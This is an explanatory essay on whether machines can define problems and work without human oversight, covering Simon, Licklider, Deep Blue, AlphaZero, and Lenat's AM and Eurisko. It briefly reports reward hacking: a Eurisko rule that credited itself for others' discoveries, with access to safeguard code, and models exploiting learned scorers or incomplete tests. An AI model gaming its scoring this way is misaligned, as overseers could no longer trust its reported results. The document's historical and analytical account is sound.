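# How far machines can define problems and work in complex systems without human oversight

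## What it means to define a problem, and what machines were thought unable to do

For most of computing's history, people chose the problem, decided what would count as success and oversaw the result, while the machine did the intensive work in between. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that people once kept for themselves, such as deciding what to try next or continuing for hours unsupervised. Its progress varies by ability, because solving a problem that somebody else has set, defining a problem and working unsupervised are separate abilities, and a machine can have one without the others.

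People have to make several decisions to turn an aim like "reduce waiting at the hospital" into a task for a machine, such as "assign these 40 operations to these 6 theatres so that total waiting time is least". They choose to reduce the wait for surgery rather than the waits for first appointments, scan results, beds or emergency care. They treat the number of theatres as fixed, which rules out evening operations, a seventh theatre or an arrangement with another hospital across town. They list the 40 operations and estimate how long each will take. They also choose to add up the waits, rather than look at the longest single wait or give urgent patients more weight.

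That last decision has large effects. There are roughly 10^54 ways to divide 40 operations among six theatres and order each theatre's list. Even so, if any theatre can take any operation and every patient is ready at the start, the hospital can achieve the smallest total by starting the shortest remaining operation whenever a theatre becomes free. The resulting roster is the best possible by the hospital's own measure, so a faster computer would produce the same one, but it leaves the longest operations until last, however urgent they are.

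Defining a problem means choosing it and stating it in a workable form, including what would count as solving it. This work used to come before the computer started. In a well-defined task, somebody has fixed the starting point, the permitted steps and the test of success before work begins. Chess is the standard example. In an open-ended task, part of the work is deciding what to aim at, what evidence would settle the question or when the task is finished. Scientists call the skill this requires in their own field research taste, which is the ability to judge, before anyone knows the results, which questions, methods and experiments are worth pursuing.

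### Well-structured and wicked problems

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon listed six characteristics of what he called a well-structured problem. Problems have these characteristics to varying degrees, depending partly on how powerful the solver is.

1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution, together with a mechanical way of applying it.
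2. Some "problem space", meaning a fixed way of describing situations, can represent the start, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider.
3. A problem space can also represent the moves from one state to another.
4. The same holds for any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem.
5. If the work involves acting on the outside world, the description of what each action does is completely accurate.
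6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The hospital roster has the first four marks, but it has the fifth only in theory, because operations overrun and emergencies arrive. A hospital is a complex system, meaning that it has many interacting parts and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might respond to an action. City traffic and large computer networks are complex systems too.

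Simon's example of an ill-structured problem was an architect designing a house. No definite test exists for a good house. The possible materials run from wood and reinforced concrete to ice and camel's hides, so nobody could write down the whole problem space. Models and drawings predict the finished building imperfectly, and Simon noted that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright had not intended them to. Architects still make progress by working on one part at a time. When an architect turns to the heating, they think of a temperature to maintain and a coldest night to allow for, and for a while they have a well-structured problem. The next part brings new requirements, which may require changes to earlier decisions.

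From this Simon concluded that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of problem. Problems start out ill structured and become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver. Even a proof in formal logic, which a machine can check line by line, may depend on an analogy with another proof that was not in the original problem space. He also concluded that AI could handle ill-structured problems without a new kind of mechanism, by combining a familiar kind of problem solver with a very large memory that kept supplying relevant considerations. The programs of 1973 had no such memory. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, reexamined the claim after four decades of further research and supported it, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure.

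Some of Simon's contemporaries held that the real problem solving happens while somebody is giving a problem its structure, and that the rest is mechanical. Simon answered that, if so, only the first of several similar tasks would count as a problem. He conceded that people spend much of their effort on structuring problems and only a fraction on solving them afterwards. Simon explained how a solver fills in a problem that somebody has handed over in rough form, but he said less about how anyone decides what to build. In his examples, the request comes from outside. A client wants a house, or, in a description he quotes of how the British navy designed a battleship, the First Sea Lord lays down the features he wants and a board approves the final drawings.

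Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, an urban planner, took up that harder part in the same year, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called the problems of public policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of the mathematician or the chess player, whose goal is clear. Most of the work on a wicked problem is stating it. Poverty was one of their examples. Tracing it to a weak regional economy already implies a different remedy from tracing it to a lack of skills. A wicked problem is also never finished; planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They can't experiment freely either, since people have to live with each attempt. Hospital waiting fits this description. It may come from a shortage of operating theatres, from too many referrals, or from beds full of patients who have nowhere to go, and each diagnosis leads to a different task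 for the computer.

Simon thought that defining a problem mostly takes knowledge that arrives at the right moment, which a machine could in principle have. But Rittel and Webber thought that people with different interests and values would keep disagreeing about what the problem was, and more knowledge does not resolve that kind of disagreement.

### Three accounts of the limit

The oldest well-known claim about what machines cannot do comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. People had to know the series of operations but not the answer, so the engine could produce results that nobody had seen and that no person could reach without error. They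 could even feed it arbitrary formulas to see what came out, although she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. She thought the engine could not anticipate a mathematical truth or follow a procedure that nobody had given it.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) divided the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, decide the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations for which the program had no routine. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the calculations, plot the graphs and do the other clerical work between decisions. The computers of 1960 solved what he called "preformulated" problems. A programmer had to foresee every alternative, and the process halted when an unforeseen one came up.

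Licklider had modest evidence for this division. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent several hours putting data from six experiments on speech intelligibility into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He also remarked that the feasibility of the clerical work had determined, to an embarrassing degree, which questions he attempted. If that is typical, a machine that does only the clerical work still changes which problems people choose.

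He did not regard the division as permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The partnership might last 10 years or 500.

By the end of the century economists wanted to know which jobs computers were changing, and this called for a line that they could measure. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. They called it non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell, and a driver's skill was one of his examples. The economists' own examples fall into four groups:

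| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic and interactive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Janitorial work, truck driving |

They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in non-routine analytic ones, with little effect on cleaners and drivers. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the main prediction. From the 1970s, routine work shrank and non-routine analytic and interactive work grew, with the change concentrated in the industries computerising fastest. They estimated that the model explained 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

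That is good evidence, but only about the computers of those decades, which ran on rules that programmers wrote. The economists were careful to say that flexible and creative tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and they noted that pattern-recognition software was under development but had so far played little part. Their examples of tasks beyond programmable rules were deciphering the handwriting on a cheque and steering a car through city traffic, which driverless taxis have since begun to do.

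People could define success in those two tasks but could not write the procedure for achieving it. The amount on a cheque is either right or wrong, and everybody knows roughly what a safe journey is, so neither task is open-ended in any strong sense. "Non-routine" and "open-ended" therefore mean different things, and only some of the entries in the table, such as forming hypotheses and managing others, are clearly both. A machine that no longer needed written rules would get past the limit that Autor and colleagues described, but it might still face the one Licklider described.

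### Language models, agents and automatic scoring

Such machines now exist. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers run very large amounts of text through it, and the training procedure slightly changes the strengths when a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn to do tasks from data instead of hand-written instructions, and that their inner workings remain poorly understood. Language models also come close to supplying the large memory that Simon found missing, since a few words in a request can call up relevant material from almost any field.

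An agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running code or searching the web, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or somebody stops it. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. One measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds a stated share of the time, usually half. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. The safety report defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and warns that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

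Developers also train models by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A task is verifiable if a program can score it quickly, for example by running tests on code or checking a proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which training maximises the average score from the checking program, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), training on verifiable tasks became a major new stage in building language models during 2025.

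It works best on verifiable tasks because they allow many attempts and reliable scoring. In another passage that Willison reproduces, Karpathy says an AI can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make many attempts and receive a reward. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that everyone should agree on what a good solution is and that the score should closely track real quality. A computer can total the waits in thousands of hospital rosters in a second. Wei's counterexample is a novel diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

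When no program can do the scoring, developers usually train a second model on human preferences and use its ratings as the score. These ratings only approximate human preferences, and the model in training tends to find outputs that score higher than they should. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that flattery can raise a learned scorer's rating but cannot change whether code passes its tests. If the tests are incomplete, however, wrong code can still pass.

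Wei goes further and proposes a law that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, so his sample contains few such tasks for comparison. More direct support comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the success of its reasoning model depended on reliable scores. For tasks without such scores, it used examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of trial and error, and it described extending trial and error on these tasks as an open challenge.

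Training on open-ended requests works to some extent. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models improved at such requests when a learned scorer judged their replies, while a checking program alone soon stopped producing gains. Training on ordinary chat requests with a learned scorer improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The experiments covered only single replies, not the long jobs that agents do. A learned scorer also passes on the preferences of the people whose judgments it learned from. With either method, people decide what counts as good before the model's first attempt.

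### Human oversight and the four questions

Human oversight can mean setting the goal, watching the work with the power to step in, or checking the result before it takes effect. These correspond closely to the jobs Licklider reserved for people, and people can give up one while keeping the others. A researcher who leaves an agent running overnight and reads its report in the morning has stopped watching but still checks. A passenger in a driverless car chooses the destination, but nobody can check a turn before the car makes it, so any protection has to come from the car itself or from somebody able to intervene in time. Oversight may also exist in name only, since a check by somebody who approves everything gives very little protection. The safety report describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust what an AI system produces without enough scrutiny.

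Four questions establish how much of the work a machine has taken over, whether it is a chess computer or a team of research agents:

- Who set the problem?
- Who defined success?
- Who could step in while the machine worked?
- Who checked the result?

Who set the problem and who defined success are separate questions because a person may hand over a problem without saying how to measure success, as the hospital director did. Who could step in and who checks the result are separate because a check at the end can catch a bad result but cannot undo an action that has already taken effect. The answer to any of the four questions may be a person, a program or nobody. Suppose the hospital's software draws up the roster at night and sends patients their appointments before anyone arrives. The director set the problem, an analyst defined success by choosing to add up the waits, nobody could step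 in, and the first person to check the result is a patient who opens the appointment letter.

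## Deep Blue: a chess machine whose problem was fully specified

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a six-game match in New York against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion.

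Chess meets most of Simon's definition of a well-structured problem, but it requires too much calculation. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, far too many for any computer to examine, so Deep Blue had to choose its moves from a partial search. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited its success to a chip that could search chess positions, a system running many such chips in parallel, extra search along critical lines, a complex way of scoring positions, and a database of grandmaster games.

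### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program looks ahead through a game tree, which branches from the current position into the positions each legal move leads to, then into those each reply leads to, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are some 1,200 positions after one move by each side and 1.5 million after two moves each. The program can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at a certain depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that gives the position a number estimating which side stands better.

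In its simplest form the formula adds up features of the position (f), each multiplied by a weight (w):

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Programmers usually score positions in pawns. A knight or bishop is worth about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Suppose both sides have equal pieces. The machine's rook stands on an open file, meaning a column without pawns, which adds 0.5. Its king is slightly exposed, which subtracts 0.2, so the score is +0.3.

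Suppose the machine has three moves to choose from, the opponent has three replies to each, and the search goes two moves deep. The table gives the score after each reply, from the machine's side.

| Machine's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to the open file | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Queen takes a pawn | +1.0 | −8.0 | skipped | −8.0 or worse |
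| Pawn forward | −0.2 | skipped | skipped | −0.2 or worse |

The program gives each move the lowest score in its row, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine. The rook move therefore scores +0.3. Taking the pawn gains 1 if the opponent overlooks the threat to the queen, but the second reply captures the queen, and 1 − 9 = −8. The program can skip the third reply, because it cannot raise the move's score above −8, which is already worse than +0.3. One reply is also enough to rule out the remaining option, the pawn move. The machine plays the rook move after scoring six positions instead of nine.

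Programmers call this alternation of best moves minimax and the shortcut alpha-beta pruning. The shortcut never changes the value of the chosen move, and it saves far more time in deeper searches. At 200 million positions a second and 35 moves per position, a program that followed every line for six moves by each side would need more than 500 years. If it always tried the strongest moves first, alpha-beta pruning would cut that to about 18 seconds. No program orders its moves perfectly, but good ordering achieves much of the saving.

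Stopping at a fixed depth can give a misleading score. If the machine could retake a piece on its next move, a score of −8 would exaggerate the loss. Chess programs therefore play out pending captures before they score a position, and Deep Blue also searched further along forcing lines. Murray Campbell, the team's AI specialist, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that Deep Blue usually looked six to eight moves ahead for each side, and 20 or more in some lines.

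Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. General-purpose processors in an IBM supercomputer searched the first part of the tree and passed the rest to 480 special chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes these chips, which Feng-hsiung Hsu designed with the whole evaluation function on each one. In an ordinary program, every extra feature in an evaluation function slows the search a little, but Deep Blue's chips checked all the features at the same time, so the team could add more to a new version of the chip without losing speed.

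In the second game, Deep Blue was going to win material with a queen move until its search found that Kasparov would get a good position in return. After about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, it switched to a bishop move that kept the gain without giving him that position. Kasparov thought that only the best human players could find such a move, and suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, explained that the search could reach everything that favoured the bishop move. Later in the game, Deep Blue made an error that would have let Kasparov force a draw by endless checks. The drawing line ran slightly beyond its search depth, and Kasparov resigned because he missed it too.

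### What people supplied

Engineers built the rules and goal of chess into Deep Blue. Campbell said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that a grandmaster would adapt easily to a slight change in how pawns move, but Deep Blue would stop working until somebody reprogrammed it.

People also chose the features. Campbell estimated that the 1997 chips could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns, and the team had to decide when each one mattered and how much it was worth. Their first values were guesses based on experience with an earlier machine. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, then played against Deep Blue day after day and reported any suspicious move, including moves it had only considered. Campbell spent most of his time working out whether the fault lay in the search, the evaluation or Benjamin's own judgment.

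Benjamin pointed out that it may be better to line up pieces behind a pawn and keep the option of opening the file later. Beginners' books recommend putting rooks on a file that is already open, but the opponent can often exchange them there. The team added a bonus for having the option to open a file when the opponent did not have it, Hsu recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). In the second game, Deep Blue massed its pieces on a file that was still closed, and Kasparov had to spend the game defending.

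The team also tried automatic tuning, with mixed results. Shortly before the match, the tuning results pointed to much higher values for king safety. The team raised the values so far that they hit a ceiling, and the evaluation no longer distinguished a very bad position from an extremely bad one. Hsu said this affected Deep Blue's play in the first game.

Grandmasters helped to choose a library of opening moves so that the machine would reach reasonable positions without long calculation. The library may have decided the last game, which Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. He allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight for a pawn and a strong attack, expecting that a computer would decline. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* reproduces remarks in which he concluded from Deep Blue's immediate reply that the team had put the sacrifice into the library. Hsu gives more weight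 to the evaluation function. The team had studied the same position two months earlier, and during the game the high values for king safety put Deep Blue a point ahead in its evaluation, although it was two points down in material. Both accounts may be right, since Deep Blue still had to conduct the attack even if the sacrifice came from the library.

The match rules let the team change the program between games. The team had made few changes under a similar rule in 1996, when Kasparov won the first match 4–2. Campbell explained in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that they had too little time to test a change properly.

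### Why intensive search paid off

A program can try out a chess move without playing it. The rules determine exactly what each move does, so the position in the computer's memory matches the one that would arise on the board, even 20 moves later. Both players can see the whole position, and the program can score every position it reaches. Faster hardware therefore lets the program look further ahead, which usually leads to better moves.

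Hsu had seen evidence of this before he built his first chip. Experiments with Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, suggested that searching one move deeper (counting each side's moves separately) added about 200 points to a program's rating. A player with a 200-point lead can expect to take about three-quarters of the points in a match. Belle was some 800 points below the world champion, so searching four moves deeper might close the gap, but would require about a thousand times the speed. Belle searched about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue searched roughly a thousand times as many.

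Search can also substitute for knowledge. A program whose evaluation function counts only captured pieces will still pin an enemy piece against its king, because a deep enough search finds that the pin wins the piece a few moves later. In the 1970s the programmers David Slate and Larry Atkin dropped their rules for picking promising moves and had their program search everything, and it played better than their carefully engineered version. Search even made up for programming mistakes, and Campbell said that chess programs with horrendous errors in their code still tended to play reasonable moves.

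Speed alone was not enough, however. Hsu and his fellow students had doubted from the start that a thousandfold increase in speed would by itself beat the champion, and after the 1996 defeat the team concluded that the machine needed more chess knowledge. They roughly doubled the speed and improved the evaluation at the same time, so the 1997 result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Six games also don't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. Later programs removed the doubt about computers in general, and by 2005 Hsu pointed out that leading players were failing to beat programs on ordinary PCs.

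These advantages hold only when nothing outside the board matters. Campbell contrasted chess with medical diagnosis, where much that matters about a patient is hard to capture in data. Searching faster would not help a machine account for symptoms that nobody recorded.

### AlphaZero learned its own evaluation

Campbell recalled that grandmasters struggled to put their intuition into terms the team could program. Autor, Levy and Murnane called this kind of knowledge non-routine. Twenty years after the match, the AI company DeepMind built the program AlphaZero without grandmasters' help. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero replaced the hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible move and predicts the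 result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

The network began with random settings, so its first predictions were worthless. AlphaZero then played against itself. Before each move it ran 800 short explorations of the game tree, favouring moves that the network rated highly and moves that it had seldom tried. It averaged the predictions along each branch, where Deep Blue's minimax kept only the best and worst scores. When a game ended, the rules supplied the true result, and the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

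(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large settings

Here z is the true result and v is the network's prediction. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it had predicted 0.6, the term would be 0.16. The second term compares p, the network's initial probability for each move, with π, the share of the search that the move received. Reducing this term brings p closer to π, so the next search starts from better guesses.

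AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised processors. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading program with hand-written features. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The two ran on different hardware, so these figures are not a measure of total computation, but AlphaZero clearly gained more from each position. During training it also found the 12 most popular human openings without an opening library. The same method, trained separately for each game, beat leading programs at Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* describes it as the first system to be both general and strong.

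People still gave AlphaZero the rules, which defined the legal moves, when a game was over and who had won. They also decided how to represent the board and counted overlong chess games as draws. AlphaZero learned on its own which positions tend to lead to a win, but people set winning as the aim.

### The four questions

People set the problem in both cases. Researchers had for decades treated chess as a test for computers, and IBM hired Hsu and Campbell to build a machine that could beat the world champion. DeepMind's researchers chose the three games and the programs to beat.

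The rules of the games defined success. Deep Blue also needed an evaluation function, which defined a good position before the game was over, and its team wrote that function by hand. AlphaZero learned its equivalent from the results of games it played against itself.

Deep Blue's team sometimes stepped in. They restarted the machine when it crashed in 1996. Both sides had agreed that people would decide on draws, because Deep Blue might otherwise have played on for hours in positions that any grandmaster knew to be level. AlphaZero's training games needed no such supervision, since the worst a bad move could do was lose a game inside a computer.

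Anyone who knows the rules can replay a game and confirm who won, but it was harder to check that Deep Blue had chosen its own moves. IBM was Kasparov's opponent, and it also sponsored the match and paid the officials. Two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that he had still not received all the printouts he had asked for. Campbell later observed that newer programs, given enough time, chose practically every move that Deep Blue had played.

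## AM and Eurisko: early programs that set their own tasks

Two decades before Deep Blue's match, Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote AM, a program that started with elementary ideas about sets and looked for new mathematical concepts and conjectures (Lenat, 1976). Nobody gave AM a theorem to prove or a list of concepts to find, and it could not win or lose. Its only aim was to work on tasks that scored highly for interest. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, applied the same approach to its own rules.

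### How AM chose its next task

AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. It began with 115 concepts, such as sets, equality and union, and most of their slots were blank. Each task was to fill in or check one slot of one concept, for example "find examples of sets". Thousands of tasks were possible at any moment, but AM could complete only about 200 in a typical run of about an hour.

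About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, narrowed the choice. Each had a condition and one or more actions, which could fill in a slot, create a concept or propose a task. In simplified form, four of them were:

- If a concept has very few examples, try a more general version of it.
- If an operation on two things is interesting, see what it does when both are the same.
- If an operation is interesting, look at its inverse.
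- If an operation turns one kind of thing into another, look at the things that give extreme results.

AM kept the proposed tasks on a list called the agenda, with the reasons for doing each one. Every reason (R) had a score between 0 and 1,000, and a formula turned the scores into a priority:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) ÷ 1,000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

A, F and C are scores for the kind of action, the slot and the concept, and the part before the multiplication sign cannot exceed 1. Suppose four reasons, scoring 200, 300, 200 and 500, support the task "check the examples of primes". The first part is then 0.648. If checking scores 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the second part is 630, so the priority is 408. AM always did the task with the highest priority, and the time it allowed in seconds was about a tenth of the priority, or 41 seconds here. When AM found something interesting, it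 raised the scores of the concepts involved, which affected what it did next.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM started with no concept of number. It tested random pairs of collections for equality and found hardly any equal pairs, so the first rule above led it to look for a more general test. One such test ignored what the members were and checked only whether two collections had the same size. AM then used one of its starting concepts, an operation for finding standard forms, to replace every member with the same symbol, so a collection of three things became (T T T). The user renamed these standard collections "numbers". Merging two of them gives addition, since (T T) and (T T T) make (T T T T T).

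AM reached multiplication by four routes, including repeated addition and pairing every member of one set with every member of another. It gave multiplication a high score because all four led to the same operation. AM then used its rule about inverses to find all the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. From such lists AM formed the concept of a number's divisors, and it used its rule about extremes to look for numbers with very few.

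| Number of divisors | What AM found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No examples |
| 1 | Only the number 1 |
| 2 | 24 examples, such as 13 |
| 3 | 11 examples, such as 49, all of them squares |

AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors and found that every root had exactly two divisors. It raised the score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user typed in the usual name for these numbers, primes.

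AM found that every number above 1 in its examples could be written as a product of primes in exactly one way, such as 2 × 2 × 3 for 12. This is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. AM then looked at sums of primes. It found that 10 is 3 + 7 or 5 + 5, that 11 is not the sum of two primes, and that every even number above 2 in its examples was. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. AM predicted that it would be "cute but useless" because a rule favoured conjectures that linked primes to the operation they came from. Primes had come from divisors, which involve multiplication, not addition.

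AM had no way to prove its conjectures, and it based both on about two dozen examples or fewer. But it sometimes chose better topics than Lenat did. It kept returning to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, although Lenat thought these numbers far less valuable than primes. AM found a regularity in the prime factors of these numbers, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

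### Why AM stalled, and how Eurisko rewrote its rules

Lenat counted two moments of insight in AM's work and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". For example, AM kept taking an operation that combined two operations into one and combining it with itself. Its choices also got worse as it moved away from sets. It started with no rules about numbers and could not make good ones, so it had to rely on rules about objects in general. Lenat described heuristics as little more than "compiled hindsight". People usually learn which questions about primes are fruitful by studying primes, but AM had no way to turn its experience into new rules.

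Eurisko treated rules as concepts, so it could alter them, try them out and score them like any other discovery. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reported that this was much harder than he had expected. AM had made new mathematics by altering short pieces of code, but altering rules in the same ways almost always made them useless. A small change might turn "if a concept has few examples, generalise it" into "if a concept has few examples, make it more specific", leaving even fewer examples. Lenat therefore designed a new language that divided each rule into many named parts, including a quick test of whether the rule might apply, a full test and the actions to take. Changing one part then usually gave a rule that at least made sense.

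Lenat also let Eurisko change the code that chose its topics, tasks and rules. He hoped it would improve this code, but its changes always caused bugs.

One of the new rules soon had almost the highest possible score, and Lenat could not see why until he watched it at work. When another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it scored well without discovering anything. Eurisko's rules had access to the program's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach.

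### The Traveller tournaments

Lenat tried Eurisko in eight fields, including number theory, chip design and fleet design. Its best-known results came from Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and fought the other players' fleets. Eurisko designed fleets and compared them in simulated battles.

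HG Starships' *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes the engineer K. Eric Drexler's account of the 1981 national tournament. The other players laughed at Eurisko's fleet, which then won every round, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before or seen anyone play it. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by the forum user collins355, lists 96 ships, of which 75 were armoured missile ships of a single design, built inside asteroids.

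The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Housman (1982) drafted changes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* after a year in which such "rocks", armed with nuclear missiles, had won instead of the sleek warships many people expected. He was writing about the year's tournaments in general, so other players may have found or copied the idea. Eurisko won again in 1982 after finding that the rules allowed a fleet to destroy its own ships, which let it keep much of its old strategy. The organisers said they would abolish the competition if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

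Lenat went through Eurisko's results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said neither could have won without the other.

The tournaments are stronger evidence than AM's discoveries in one respect, because the fleets had to beat opponents who had no interest in Lenat's success. But they are evidence of a different ability, because the game's rules fixed the budget, the permitted designs and the conditions for victory. Designing a fleet was therefore much closer to playing chess than to choosing a question in mathematics.

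### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of a wider fault in AI research, that people built impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They argued that the published account of AM did not match the program. Lenat had described a simple loop that picked a task and applied separate rules to it, but several of the rules he published could be one large block of code in the program. Lenat conceded this, and said that if each block counted as one rule, AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He maintained that he had described the loop correctly, but agreed that AI needed better standards of reporting.

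The objection matters because nobody could tell from the published account how much the general rules had contributed. Lenat had acknowledged in 1976 that he could not easily measure each rule's contribution, because the code mixed many rules together.

Lenat also overstated AM's independence. His *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* described AM as an experiment in independent theory formation, the opposite extreme from rote learning. He had written in 1976 that the user gave AM no help in its best run, but his record of that run shows the user supplying better procedures for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors. AM had already defined these operations and selected them for study, so the user sped up its work but did not choose its direction. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) also reported that AM had rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour.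 Lenat's thesis counted about 200 new concepts, of which some two dozen were significant and 60 or 70 were worthless.

Lenat and Brown (1984) replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* by explaining AM's early success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to a short, mathematically meaningful Lisp program often produces another meaningful one. For instance, TIMES(x, y) multiplies two numbers, and replacing y with x gives TIMES(x, x), which squares a number. Lisp had no such connection with heuristics, so altering Eurisko's rules in the same way had failed.

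This explanation is convincing, but if many small changes to the code already led to sensible mathematics, AM's rules had an easier job than it seemed. Lenat had not realised when he wrote AM that its success depended partly on the choice of Lisp.

Lenat's experiments suggest how much the rules and scores contributed. When he gave every concept the same starting score, AM made largely the same discoveries but took about three times as long to make each one. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. When he combined equal starting scores with random choice from the whole agenda, and kept even the weakest tasks on it, AM was at least a hundred times slower. AM's speed therefore depended much more on putting promising tasks ahead of poor ones than on the exact scores.

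Lenat also gave AM about 20 concepts from geometry without adding any rules, and it discovered congruent and similar triangles. This counts against the suspicion that he had tailored every rule to numbers. But when he removed the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers.

Lenat ran these tests on his own program. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain what it did. Such studies are now easier because the source code of both programs has turned up in public archives, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

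AM chose its own next steps and reached some important concepts that nobody had set as targets. It worked within a small area that mathematicians already knew well, and it used Lenat's judgment of what makes a concept interesting. That judgment is a simple form of research taste, which researchers in 2026 are testing in language models.

### Who set, scored and checked the work

Lenat chose AM's field and starting concepts, and AM then set its own tasks. Eurisko could also create new rules and topics, but the organisers of the Traveller tournaments set the problem that made it famous.

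Lenat defined success for AM by writing the formulas that scored its reasons and tasks. AM could change a concept's score but could not write a new scoring formula. For Eurisko in the game Traveller, success meant winning under the organisers' rules.

Users could interrupt AM at any time to pick a different task or tell it, for example, that sets were more interesting than numbers. Lenat estimated that good guidance made AM two or three times faster. He intervened in Eurisko by removing some rules and rewarding others between runs.

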